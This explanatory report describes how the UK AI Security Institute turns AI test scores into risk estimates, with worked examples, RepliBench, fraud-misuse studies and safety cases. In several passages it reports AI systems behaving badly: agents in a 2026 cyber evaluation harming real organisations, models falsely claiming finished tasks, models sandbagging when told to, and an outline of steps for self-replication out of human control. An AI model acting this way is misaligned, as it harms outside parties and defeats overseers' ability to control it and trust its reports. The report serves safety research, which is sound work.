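# How the UK AI Security Institute connects AI test results to real-world harm

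## What the institute set out to do, and why a test score is not a risk estimate

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. It tests advanced AI systems for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as attacks on computer networks or the misuse of biology, and shares its findings with ministers, allied governments and the companies that build the systems. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it on 14 February 2025. It reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Developers have agreed to let it test leading models before release.

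No law requires developers to give AISI access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that by 12 October the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest models again. AISI also does not license or ban AI systems. In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers ruled out using AISI's evaluations to designate any system as "safe" and left release decisions to others. AISI's role is to provide information, so its usefulness depends largely on whether its test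 results provide any evidence about harm outside the test.

### A lock-picking test and a burglary rate

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do under set conditions. The AI Safety Institute (2024), in an early statement of its approach, listed several kinds: automated question sets, "red-teaming" (specialists probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards), tests of AI agents that plan and use tools with little supervision, and studies of how much a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as internet search. Risk is a different quantity, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

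Suppose a locksmith gives a hundred untrained people half an hour each to open a common front-door lock, and ten succeed. Another hundred get the same lock and the same amount of time, plus a new pocket guide, and forty succeed. The baseline is the success rate without the new guide, which is ten per cent. The uplift is how much better people do with the guide than with what they had before, which is a rise of 30 percentage points. Both figures may be sound, but they don't measure how often burglaries happen.

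To get a burglary rate, someone has to know about the town. Say that thieves there try to pick ten locks a year. At the old success rate one of them gets in; with the guide, four do, which makes three extra burglaries. Now say that the guide tempts people who would never have tried, and attempts rise to 500 a year. The same forty per cent now means 200 burglaries. Put an alarm in every house that drives off nine intruders in ten, and the 200 fall to 20. How much those 20 matter depends on whether the thieves leave with a bicycle or with the contents of a safe. (Some of them would have broken a window if they had not had the guide, so total burglaries go up by less than the number of picked locks.) As a rough sum:

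yearly harm by this route = attempts × chance of success per attempt × share that nothing else stops × loss per success

The locksmith's test gives a value for only the second term. That value comes from conditions easier than a real break-in, with the lock clamped to a bench in a quiet room and no dog nearby.

A risk model describes the whole chain: who tries, how often, by what steps, what stands in the way, and what follows if they succeed. It may include numbers or use only words. Some AISI texts call it a "threat model", mostly when they focus on who acts and how. "Baseline" can also mean the level of harm without the AI system, which here is the number of burglaries in the town before anybody printed the guide.

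The institute's first published results show how easily a test score can be mistaken for a risk estimate. The institute reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This steep rise in knowledge affects the risk only if dangerous people were held back by a lack of knowledge, rather than a lack of materials or laboratory skill, and no set of questions can settle that. In another early project, Apollo Research, a partner organisation, set up a language model as a stock trader at an invented company and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time. The institute presented this as a single example that should not be used to infer how often such behaviour would happen in real use.

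In a third case, experts at the security company Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks and scored language models on each task against expert performance. They concluded that the models might be able to help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The institute disclosed that this finding rested on the experts' judgement, with no comparison group of people working without a model. Their judgement is some evidence of uplift, but the study did not measure it.

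### What the institute said in 2024

The February 2024 statement contains definitions and lists of test methods and concerns, but little on how to estimate risk from a test result. The closest it comes is a plan for uplift studies, which the institute hoped would give it a grounded view of what models add to the abilities of "bad actors".

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published on 24 October 2024, the AI Security Institute reports that it has begun to map the pathways from a measured ability to a real-world harm. Without detailed risk modelling, it writes under the heading "Risk modelling and capability thresholds", "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". The institute gives three reasons why this modelling is hard. A general-purpose system has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong. Factors outside the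 system affect the risk, so testing the system alone will never be enough. A detailed risk model also often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them.

The post also shows how a risk model should shape a test. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the test prompts should read like a beginner's, perhaps copied from recorded conversations. If the harm could come by several routes, the tests have to cover all of them. The institute had found that a model's performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a model that did poorly in one area might still do well in another. Where the real task is too dangerous to set, evaluators need a stand-in and evidence that it is a fair one.

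Baselines need the same care. The institute compares models with other leading models or with people, who may be experts or novices depending on the risk model. Whoever designs the test must also decide whether those people may use the internet, how much time they get, and whether they have an incentive to try hard. Each choice changes the baseline, and therefore the measured uplift.

The most useful idea in the post is probably its proposal to combine automated tests with studies of human volunteers. Automated tests are quick, but they do not resemble real use, and the institute warns against drawing strong claims from them alone. Human studies come closer to the question that matters, but are far too slow to run on everything. The institute therefore proposed using human studies to find out what level of ability should cause concern, then using automated tests to watch for that level. It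 sketched three tiers: automated checks within days, more manual work over one to two weeks, and full expert probing, with human studies where needed, over several weeks. A worrying result in one tier would trigger the next. The scheme works only if the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones, because a problem the quick tests miss may never lead to further testing. The institute listed whether they do as an open question.

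The last element was the capability threshold, a specific ability that indicates severe risk, that a test can detect, and that should trigger some action. The institute aimed to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as crossing it.

### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025. The agenda names six areas of risk: cyber misuse, "dual-use science" (scientific ability that can serve good or bad ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, and AI's influence on people. Other chapters cover protective measures and the science of testing.

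The institute states the link between tests and harm most plainly in the cyber chapter, where it says it creates frameworks "for relating model evaluations to real world risks", so that the results can go into risk assessments. Before this step, the team identifies attack scenarios that could do great damage, works out what an AI system would have to be able to do in each, and asks how much expertise an attacker would need to make the system do it.

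The sentence is in the present tense and appears under "Methods", as if the work were already under way. The chapter's list of future work suggests it was less complete. By then the cyber team had built more than 80 automated evaluations. It still planned to calibrate its tests against human baselines, compare less skilled people using AI with similar people using only the internet, and find out which abilities are likely to be bottlenecks, meaning steps that are hard today and without which the harm does not happen. Those are the parts that turn a score into evidence about risk. In May 2025, the tests seem to have been much further along than the work linking them to harm.

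Risk modelling appears elsewhere in the agenda under various names, though none of the ten chapters is devoted to it. The criminal misuse team develops "threat models" with the Home Office and law enforcement, and plans to break its risk models down into "load bearing activities". The autonomous systems team uses hazard analysis methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. The safeguards team, which studies the protections that developers build around their models, traces the routes that different types of attacker are likely to take.

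There is a fair case for this arrangement, because committing a profitable fraud and an AI system copying itself across the internet involve few of the same steps, and the experts on each work in different offices. But it makes the institute's reasoning harder to follow from end to end. In the agenda, the institute doesn't explain in one place how it gets from a score to a risk, or whether its teams mean the same thing by a high risk, so readers have no obvious way to compare a finding about cyberattacks with one about fraud.

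The aim was already in the 2024 texts, but the organisation around it was new. Criminal misuse, part of the societal impacts team's remit in October 2024, now had its own chapter and research plans. Societal resilience was a new activity for 2025. Connecting tests to real-world risk was now a stated part of the cyber team's ordinary work, whereas seven months earlier the institute had "started mapping out" that connection.

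The earlier plan to set capability thresholds in advance has no counterpart in the agenda, which mentions thresholds only in passing, in the chapter on getting the best performance out of a model. It is unclear from the agenda whether the institute dropped the plan or continued it privately. The gap remained in November 2026, at least in national policy. In the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs put missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and argued that such decisions belong to the government, which is answerable to Parliament. On that account, a minister with a good risk estimate would have no agreed threshold to compare it with.

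### What outsiders cannot check

The AI Security Institute says its agenda is incomplete because the work is sensitive: "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". It also says the document will not cover the details of its work on dual-use science.

The 2024 texts give two reasons for confidentiality. In February, the AI Safety Institute explained that it kept its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer who knew the questions could, for instance, train a model to do well or badly on them. The second reason, given in October, is that risk models draw on sensitive knowledge of how to do harm. This especially affects the link between tests and risk, and it is hard to see a way round it, because the more exact a risk model becomes, the more it resembles a set of instructions.

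Outsiders can therefore check whether a published study had a proper baseline, whether its volunteers resembled the attackers in question, and whether its conclusion goes further than the data. They cannot check which scenarios the institute considered and rejected, what it assumes about the number and skill of attackers, or whether its unpublished tests agree with the published ones. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a similar complaint about AI companies in the founding paper, which said that most testing of advanced models happened inside the companies and that no external party could verify the results. AISI has no product to sell, so it lacks the most obvious motive to make a model look good, but the public still has to trust the institute about its unpublished work.

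The restriction affects biology and chemistry most. In 2024 the institute singled out chemical and biological misuse, together with cyberattacks, as the areas where harm could be particularly large. The agenda covers cyberattacks in a full chapter of methods and plans, but its only text on dual-use science is a one-line definition and the note. The AI Security Institute does publish individual studies. Its list of posts includes two from 26 October 2026, one on whether filtering the training data of open protein models works as a safeguard, and the other on whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Other scientists can examine such work on its merits, but they can't tell from the agenda where either result would enter a risk model or how much it would change the estimate.

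## From a feared harm to a set of tests

The AI Security Institute has published enough about cyberattacks, crime and autonomous systems to show how it gets from a feared harm to a test. The chapters on these areas in its research agenda follow much the same order of work, though the agenda doesn't set out a single method. An invented example illustrates this order.

Suppose the worry is that criminals will use an AI system to lock up a hospital's records and demand a ransom. AISI would settle the details of the scenario with the National Cyber Security Centre, or with the Home Office and law enforcement if the crime were not a cyberattack. It would then specify the type of attacker, because a gang with its own programmers needs less help from an AI system than a teenager with a grudge, who may also not know how to get good answers out of one. Next it would list the steps of the attack: breaking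 into the network, spreading to critical machines, disabling the backups, locking the records and collecting the money.

Not all of these steps are worth testing. If the teenager can already get in with a stolen password but doesn't know how to spread from one laptop to the rest of the network, then spreading is the bottleneck. The evaluators would therefore test how well a model can spread through a network, since help with that would change what the teenager can do and a better ransom note would not. They would also give the test to people, because a score of seven tasks out of ten is hard to interpret without knowing whether a student could do the same.

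AISI has not always followed that order. Its cyber team built many of its tests before identifying the bottlenecks, so some may measure skills that are not bottlenecks. The calibration is also less precise than it looks. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), cyber tasks range from novice level to a level that takes a person ten years of experience, but the figures for how long each task takes a human are experts' estimates rather than measured times.

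### Attack scenarios, load-bearing activities and fault trees

Once the cyber team knows which abilities an attack requires, it tests for them with automated tests and with "expert probing", in which cyber and AI specialists work on a task with the model and try to find the least human help it needs. The amount of help matters because a model that needs an expert's help is of little use to a beginner.

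The AI Security Institute does not define the "load bearing activities" that its criminal misuse team wants to find, but the phrase presumably means the parts of a crime that the rest depends on. These are close to bottlenecks but perhaps not identical. A romance scam, for example, depends on keeping up affectionate messages for weeks, which is slow but not hard. An AI system that wrote the messages could let one offender court fifty people at once. A search for load-bearing steps might catch this risk, which a search for steps that are too difficult today would miss. The team's early tests were cruder than either search. The team sent single written requests for criminal help to a range of models, and another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal, which measures willingness more than usefulness.

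With autonomous systems there may be no criminal at all, because the AI system itself is the actor. Here the institute borrows fault tree analysis, which starts from the accident and works backwards. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, lists what would have to happen for it to occur, and repeats this for each item until the items are small enough to test. AND joins items that must all happen, and OR joins items of which any one is enough. A much simplified tree for an AI system that copies itself out of human control might run:

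- The system keeps copies of itself running outside anyone's control. This requires:
  - it obtains its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model), by stealing them from the developer OR by downloading them if they are public
  - AND it obtains computing power, by paying through a bank account OR paying in cryptocurrency OR persuading a person to pay
  - AND it installs a working copy on the new machines
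  - AND it keeps that copy running without anyone removing it

A model that cannot install a working copy cannot bring about the event at the top, however well it does on other steps. Failing to open a bank account may not matter, because it rules out only one of three ways to pay. An average score does not show this difference. If a model manages the four main steps 90, 80, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, its average is 57.5 per cent, but it gets through all four only 3.6 per cent of the time, assuming the steps are independent. Alternatives joined by OR raise the chance of success. Two independent routes that succeed 10 and 60 per cent of the time give a 64 per cent chance that at least one works.

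The steps are seldom independent, which is one reason to draw sub-capabilities as a graph instead of a tree. In what the agenda calls a "directed acyclic graph", arrows run from each basic skill to the larger abilities that depend on it, and never loop back. One skill can support several abilities. For instance, skill at administering remote servers would help a system both install a copy and keep it running, so one improvement in a new model can make both steps easier.

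System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) deals with accidents in which no single part breaks. The analyst maps who is supposed to control a system, what instructions they can give and what information they get back, then looks for instructions that would cause harm if given, omitted or given too late. For example, a human reviewer might approve an AI agent's action a minute before the monitoring software raises an alarm. The action goes through even though both worked as intended. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI systems that escape human direction. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does the same for a generic AI company, using a description of its controls pieced together from published model documentation, risk reports, blog posts and talks. AISI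 can ask developers directly and says it does so regularly, which helps because STPA depends on knowing how the controls work.

These differences between teams may be shrinking. AISI's recruitment notice *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* shows that cyber and autonomous systems now share a team. The agenda gives no methods for chemistry and biology, but AISI's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* confirms that staff do threat modelling to understand "realistic pathways to harm".

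### RepliBench: taking self-replication apart

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from spring 2025, applies a modified fault tree to self-replication. *RepliBench* has 20 evaluations made up of 65 tasks, grouped under four headings: obtaining weights, obtaining resources such as money and computing power, replicating onto new machines, and persisting there. The tasks range from setting up a bitcoin wallet to building a system that controls a whole network of machines. Where possible, they use simulated payment processors and cloud providers instead of real ones.

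The best of the seven models in the first round scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine. But the score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each try scores above 50%. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can do a step at all, but it greatly overstates how well the model would do if its first mistake got it locked out.

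AISI later tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at replicating and persisting. AISI warned that the tasks are simplified, that a real system would have to do several of them in sequence undetected, and that success on the tests does not guarantee real-world success.

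The rise is strong evidence of fast progress on the individual steps. It is weaker evidence about the whole capability, because all four main steps are required and models lagged on the late ones. A jump in persistence alone would be stronger evidence of danger than the same gain spread over steps that models already did well. The figures also come from systems that are now more than a year old, so the late steps may no longer be the weak ones.

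### Testing help with fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) follows the procedure more closely than anything else AISI has published on crime. The researchers started with the legal offence of fraud by false representation and divided it into six stages: planning, intelligence gathering, falsification, engagement with the victim, evasion and scaling up. They chose romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft, each with three kinds of offender: a person without technical skill, a person with it, and an organised group. Police specialists and policy officials reviewed the work from the first map of the crime to the scoring.

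For each scenario, the researchers wrote a series of requests that followed the stages in order, as a real offender's conversation might. One version was openly criminal, and another split the same job into innocent-looking questions. An automated grader scored every answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether an offender could use the material directly, and "information access" measured whether the model gathered information better than a basic web search would. A refusal scored about 1, and information anyone can find online scored about 2.

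In more than 20,000 runs on 14 models, 88.5% of answers scored low on actionability and 67.5% scored low on information access. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary for general readers, reports that 5 to 7% of answers looked ready to use or showed specialist insight, nearly all of them from models whose safeguards had been weakened or removed. Innocent-looking questions raised the average score by 0.86 points on actionability and 1.20 on information access, while standard prompts for getting round safeguards made almost no difference. With innocent-looking questions, a small "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the highest predicted score for actionability, 3.26, and Anthropic's far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.45.

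The data are too limited to support AISI's conclusion that safety training, not capability, determines the risk of misuse. Both uncensored models were small, and the study didn't include a leading model with its safeguards removed. The results therefore show how much help the models gave, but not how much the strongest could have given. The type of offender also barely affected the scores, but the scores only rate the model's answer. An organised group may be able to do much more with the same advice than a lone beginner.

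Other limits concern the risk model. The statistical analysis has terms for the model, the scenario, the offender and the style of request, but none for the stage of the crime, so a low average could hide useful help at the one step that holds offenders back. The researchers had no comparison group using ordinary web search and relied instead on experts' judgment of what is easy to find. They also tested only text, although they note that much reported AI fraud involves synthetic images and video. The study provides good evidence that 2025 models with their safeguards in place gave little written help with these three crimes, but little evidence about AI-assisted fraud in general.

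### When failing the test is the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, showed how a developer could write a safety case from capability tests. They argued from "inability", meaning that if a system fails suitable tests, it cannot bring about the feared scenario.

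The worked example is a person with some technical background but no hacking expertise who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators cannot test this on a real power station, so they use proxy tasks called "capture the flag" puzzles, where the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. If the AI system cannot raise this person's performance on the puzzles to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer infers that it could not do so against the real target. If it cannot help with the easiest attacks, it is also unlikely to help with harder ones.

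The last inference is shaky because an attack that is easy for people may be hard for a model, and vice versa, as AISI's own uneven cyber results suggest. It also requires the developer to know what the easiest attacks are, although governments keep some methods secret. The template has no test for wholly new kinds of attack. It relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the system, but that plan fails if the developer has published the weights.

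The puzzles must also be fair stand-ins for the real job, because failure on them is informative only if they are no harder than that job or need a skill that it also needs. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer in a hurry to release might pick puzzles its system happens to fail. The apprentice threshold depends on knowing how well people do without AI, but volunteers in a study may lack a criminal's motivation. Goemans and colleagues concede that a shortage of reliable human data makes the whole argument less credible.

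Finally, the failure has to reflect a real lack of ability. A system may also fail because the evaluator didn't give it the right tools or because it didn't try. In the RepliBench runs, some models reported finishing tasks they had never started, and others identified their environment as a simulation and refused to continue. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought models were very unlikely to be capable of "sandbagging" (underperforming on purpose). A year later AISI had confirmed that models could do it subtly when told to, though it had not found one doing so unprompted.

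The argument was strongest when models were weak. In August 2024, AISI wrote that existing models lacked the abilities for certain severe harms, such as irreversible loss of control, so arguments from capability tests were enough. That November, AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warned that confidence should fall as results approach the thresholds. Results soon approached them, with success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rising from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025, the year in which a model first completed an expert-level task. By spring 2026, AISI had seen two models complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks.

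The template's own example no longer works for leading models, so their developers must argue from safeguards or close supervision instead. Passing a proxy task only removes a reason for thinking the scenario impossible, and doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. Inability remains a useful argument for weaker systems and for individual steps that models still can't perform. AISI also expects arguments about safeguards to keep relying on inability, because safeguards against misuse offer little protection if the system can do serious damage on its own initiative.

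### How the breakdown goes wrong

A risk model can omit a pathway to harm. The usual cyber scenario involves a person who uses AI to attack others. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in July 2026, agents undergoing a routine cyber evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The evaluation itself was the route to harm, so testing for hostile use would not have revealed it.

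The analyst can also pick the wrong bottleneck. In RepliBench, every model failed a bank-style identity check, which it had to pass with a selfie and a matching picture of a forged identity card. AISI listed this among the few tasks holding self-replication back. But in the simplified tree, the check blocks only one way to pay. The same models handled cryptocurrency well, and AISI acknowledged that a human helper could get round the check. It also expected scores on the check to rise soon, because image generators had improved since the tests ran. The opposite mistake is to worry about a skill that attackers don't need. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that researchers have put much effort into capabilities that never became practical threats. It proposes assessing attackers' working conditions and the likely damage alongside what a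 model can do.

A test that is easier than the real step is more informative when the model fails than when it passes. A model that fails a simplified break-in would almost certainly fail a real one, so an easy test strengthens an inability argument. A pass overstates the danger, because the real break-in is harder. As models improve, more of AISI's results are passes, and tests that were good at ruling out dangerous abilities are less suited to showing that a model has them.

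### The least developed risk models

Turning a feared harm into tests is hardest for loss of control, where people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system, because there are no police case files to draw on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that experts disagree widely about how likely it is, and that systems at the start of the year showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to cause it.

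In early 2026 AISI advertised for a new team to work on the problem. The job notice, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, survives as a repost on an outside jobs site, with a deadline of 8 March. It describes risk models for AI agents as "far less developed" than those for cybersecurity or for chemical and biological harm. The team would work in the opposite order to the cyber team. It would first describe particular scenarios in detail, such as an AI system that deceives its developer while working inside the company, setting out each scenario's causes, assumptions and plausibility. It would then turn the uncertain points into specifications for AISI's testers, asking which test would reveal most about whether a pathway is viable. It would also work out which pathways stay open once protective measures are in place.

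AISI's list of blog posts up to 26 October 2026 includes none under the team's name. If the team has produced risk models, they may be too sensitive to publish. Outside work suggests that much remains to be done. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, scored existing studies on how well they measure what they are meant to measure and how far their results apply outside the test. It rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak on the present evidence, but attributed this to immature tests, not to any finding that the risk is low.

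## Reading a test result as evidence about the world

The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI's fullest public account of its results, combines two years of tests on more than 30 unnamed systems. AISI warns that the report "should not be read as a forecast" and that the evaluations do not capture every factor behind real-world impact. An appendix lists three of these factors: latency (how long a system takes to respond), cost, and the difficulty of fitting a system into existing equipment and ways of working. A model that finds a security hole in a test may be too slow or too expensive to do the same across ten thousand real networks.

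Some readers will probably treat the trends as forecasts anyway. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls the report an authoritative picture of what leading systems can and cannot do, and officials plan to use the report to inform policy. AISI promised regular editions, but its list of posts included no second one as of 26 October 2026. The 2025 figures therefore describe old models, although AISI has since updated its cyber results.

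### What the error bars leave out

Many charts in the Trends Report have error bars. To calculate them, AISI usually ran each task ten times per model, worked out the success rate for each task, and measured how much those rates varied from task to task:

standard error = standard deviation of the task success rates ÷ √(number of tasks)

Suppose a model averages 50% over 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The standard error is 4 points. With 400 similar tasks it would be 2 points, and AISI would have a more precise estimate of how the model does on tasks of this kind. The locksmith from the burglary example could likewise narrow his error bar by testing more locks on the bench, but he would still learn nothing about opening a lock on a door with a dog behind it.

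A narrow error bar is therefore no evidence that a result holds outside the test. The charts don't show the error that comes from applying a test result to the real world, which may be much larger than the error they do show. The formula for the error bars also treats the tasks as independent. If twenty of them depend on one skill, the bars are probably too narrow even for estimating performance on similar tasks.

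### From exam questions to simulated attacks

Question sets are the tests furthest from real-world harm. AISI wrote one set for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best model scored about 60% higher than the specialists in biology, or roughly 61%. The questions mostly test knowledge, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes knowledge alone as "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives.

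Long written tasks give slightly better evidence about the world than question sets do. The model writes a protocol, which is a complete set of instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other language models grade the protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means it lacks at least one essential component. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI checked the grading by testing selected protocols in a real laboratory, so these scores have been compared with real results, unlike scores on the question sets. But even a sound protocol is useful only to someone who can follow it.

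Agent tasks require the model to act. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. For cyberattacks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) uses narrow tasks to test single skills and cyber ranges (simulated networks) to test whether a model can plan and sustain a long attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

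AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A range can reveal weaknesses that narrow tasks miss, because a model may be able to do each step separately but fail to carry them out in sequence. With only ten attempts, however, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

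### What 4.7 times the odds means

In an uplift study by AISI, non-experts wrote protocols for a difficult biology procedure, some with leading AI models and others with only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

Odds are not the same as probability. They are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 10% chance of success means odds of 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 0.52, which is a 34% chance. In general, if *p* is the success rate without AI:

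success rate with AI = 4.7*p* ÷ (1 − *p* + 4.7*p*)

AISI gives neither the internet group's success rate nor the number of participants, so *p* has to be an assumption.

| Assumed success rate, internet only | Success rate with AI | Range for odds of 2.8 to 7.9 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3% to 7% |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% |
| 40% | 76% | 65% to 84% |

The interval is well above 1, so AI very likely did help with this task. How much it helped in practice depends on the success rate without AI, which was not published. If that baseline is 1%, nearly everyone still fails with AI, but if it is 40%, most people succeed with AI, though they are less than twice as likely to succeed as they were without it. Publishing the baseline would show which case is closer to the truth, and it is hard to see how that would help an attacker more than the published ratio does.

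To cause harm, someone with a feasible plan must still obtain the materials, do the work and avoid getting caught. If only one feasible plan in fifty led to a finished product, raising the chance of a feasible plan from 10% to 34% would raise the chance of a finished product from 0.2% to about 0.7%. The increase would be larger if AI helped with the later steps too.

AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Completing a laboratory task is closer to real-world harm than producing a written plan, but AISI has not published the success rates or a comparison with people who had no model. The novices who consulted the model more may also have been more determined, which could explain why they succeeded more often.

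### What people do with the systems

Evidence of how AI is actually used avoids the problem of artificial tests. AISI collected 27,899 public listings of connectors, the software that lets AI agents use outside tools, and examined more than 1,000 related to finance. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let an agent carry out transactions, not just read data.

That is a real change, but it is weak evidence of harm, because AISI did not check the publishers' claims, a listing doesn't show that anyone uses the tool, and most transfers of money are innocent. An incident is better evidence of danger, and it can reveal behaviour that a capability score does not measure. In the July 2026 testing incident, agents overstepped their task in 10 of 122 runs, though AISI could not say how likely such behaviour was outside testing.

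The absence of incidents is evidence too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was released without causing a catastrophe. This evidence is weak, because attackers may need time to adopt a new tool, safeguards may stop some of them, and victims don't always disclose attacks. Still, it counts against reading a high score as a sign of immediate disaster.

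### Why a score can be too low

AISI thinks its tests may underestimate what models can do, especially for a determined attacker. It often cannot retrain a model for the task, and it does not always build custom tools. In one experiment, its staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around a leading model, and the model's success rate on practice cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

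The computing budget can matter much more. Evaluators usually count it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and stop the model when it reaches a limit. This limit affects AISI's best-known measure of progress, the cyber time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months, which means it grows almost threefold in a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The revised estimate uses an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI kept the limit low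 because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate the horizon.

Some of the uncertainty could go either way. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests could not show where it would start to fail. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the others. The trend comes from a small number of models, although leaving out any one of the earlier models keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The acceleration looks real, but its pace is much less certain than a figure like 4.7 months suggests.

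AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) shows how much the token limit lowers measured capability. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, because the longest task in the May suite took 12 hours. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, which made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

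A bigger computing budget raises scores on some tests much more than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that evaluators normally use with much larger ones. The increase added about 12 percentage points on research-level mathematics problems, but only 0.3 points on one software test whose usual budget was already large, and almost nothing on a test of medical conversations. More computing power seems to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by trying a cyberattack to see if it works. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that AISI's biology scores are too low by a similar amount.

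The test method can also overstate a model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. In some runs, including all the cyber ones, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. On a broad exam of expert knowledge, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. A real attacker can often tell whether a break-in has worked, but someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks that it failed.

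The right budget for a test depends on the risk model. A single score at one budget cannot represent both a government's hackers, who can pay for many long runs, and a teenager with a stolen credit card, who may get only a few short ones.

### Why a score can be too high

"The Last Ones" is easier than a real attack because the attacker starts inside the network, no defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

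Later results have the same limit. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The rise from three successes to six on the first range could be luck. Finishing the second range is better evidence of improvement, but that range was undefended too. In April, AISI planned new ranges with active monitoring and a live response to attacks.

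AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a two-week exercise that came closer to real-world conditions. Staff tested whether models could find configuration mistakes in the institute's own cloud systems. Although the systems were real, the exercise tested how models could help a defender who owned them, not an attack from outside.

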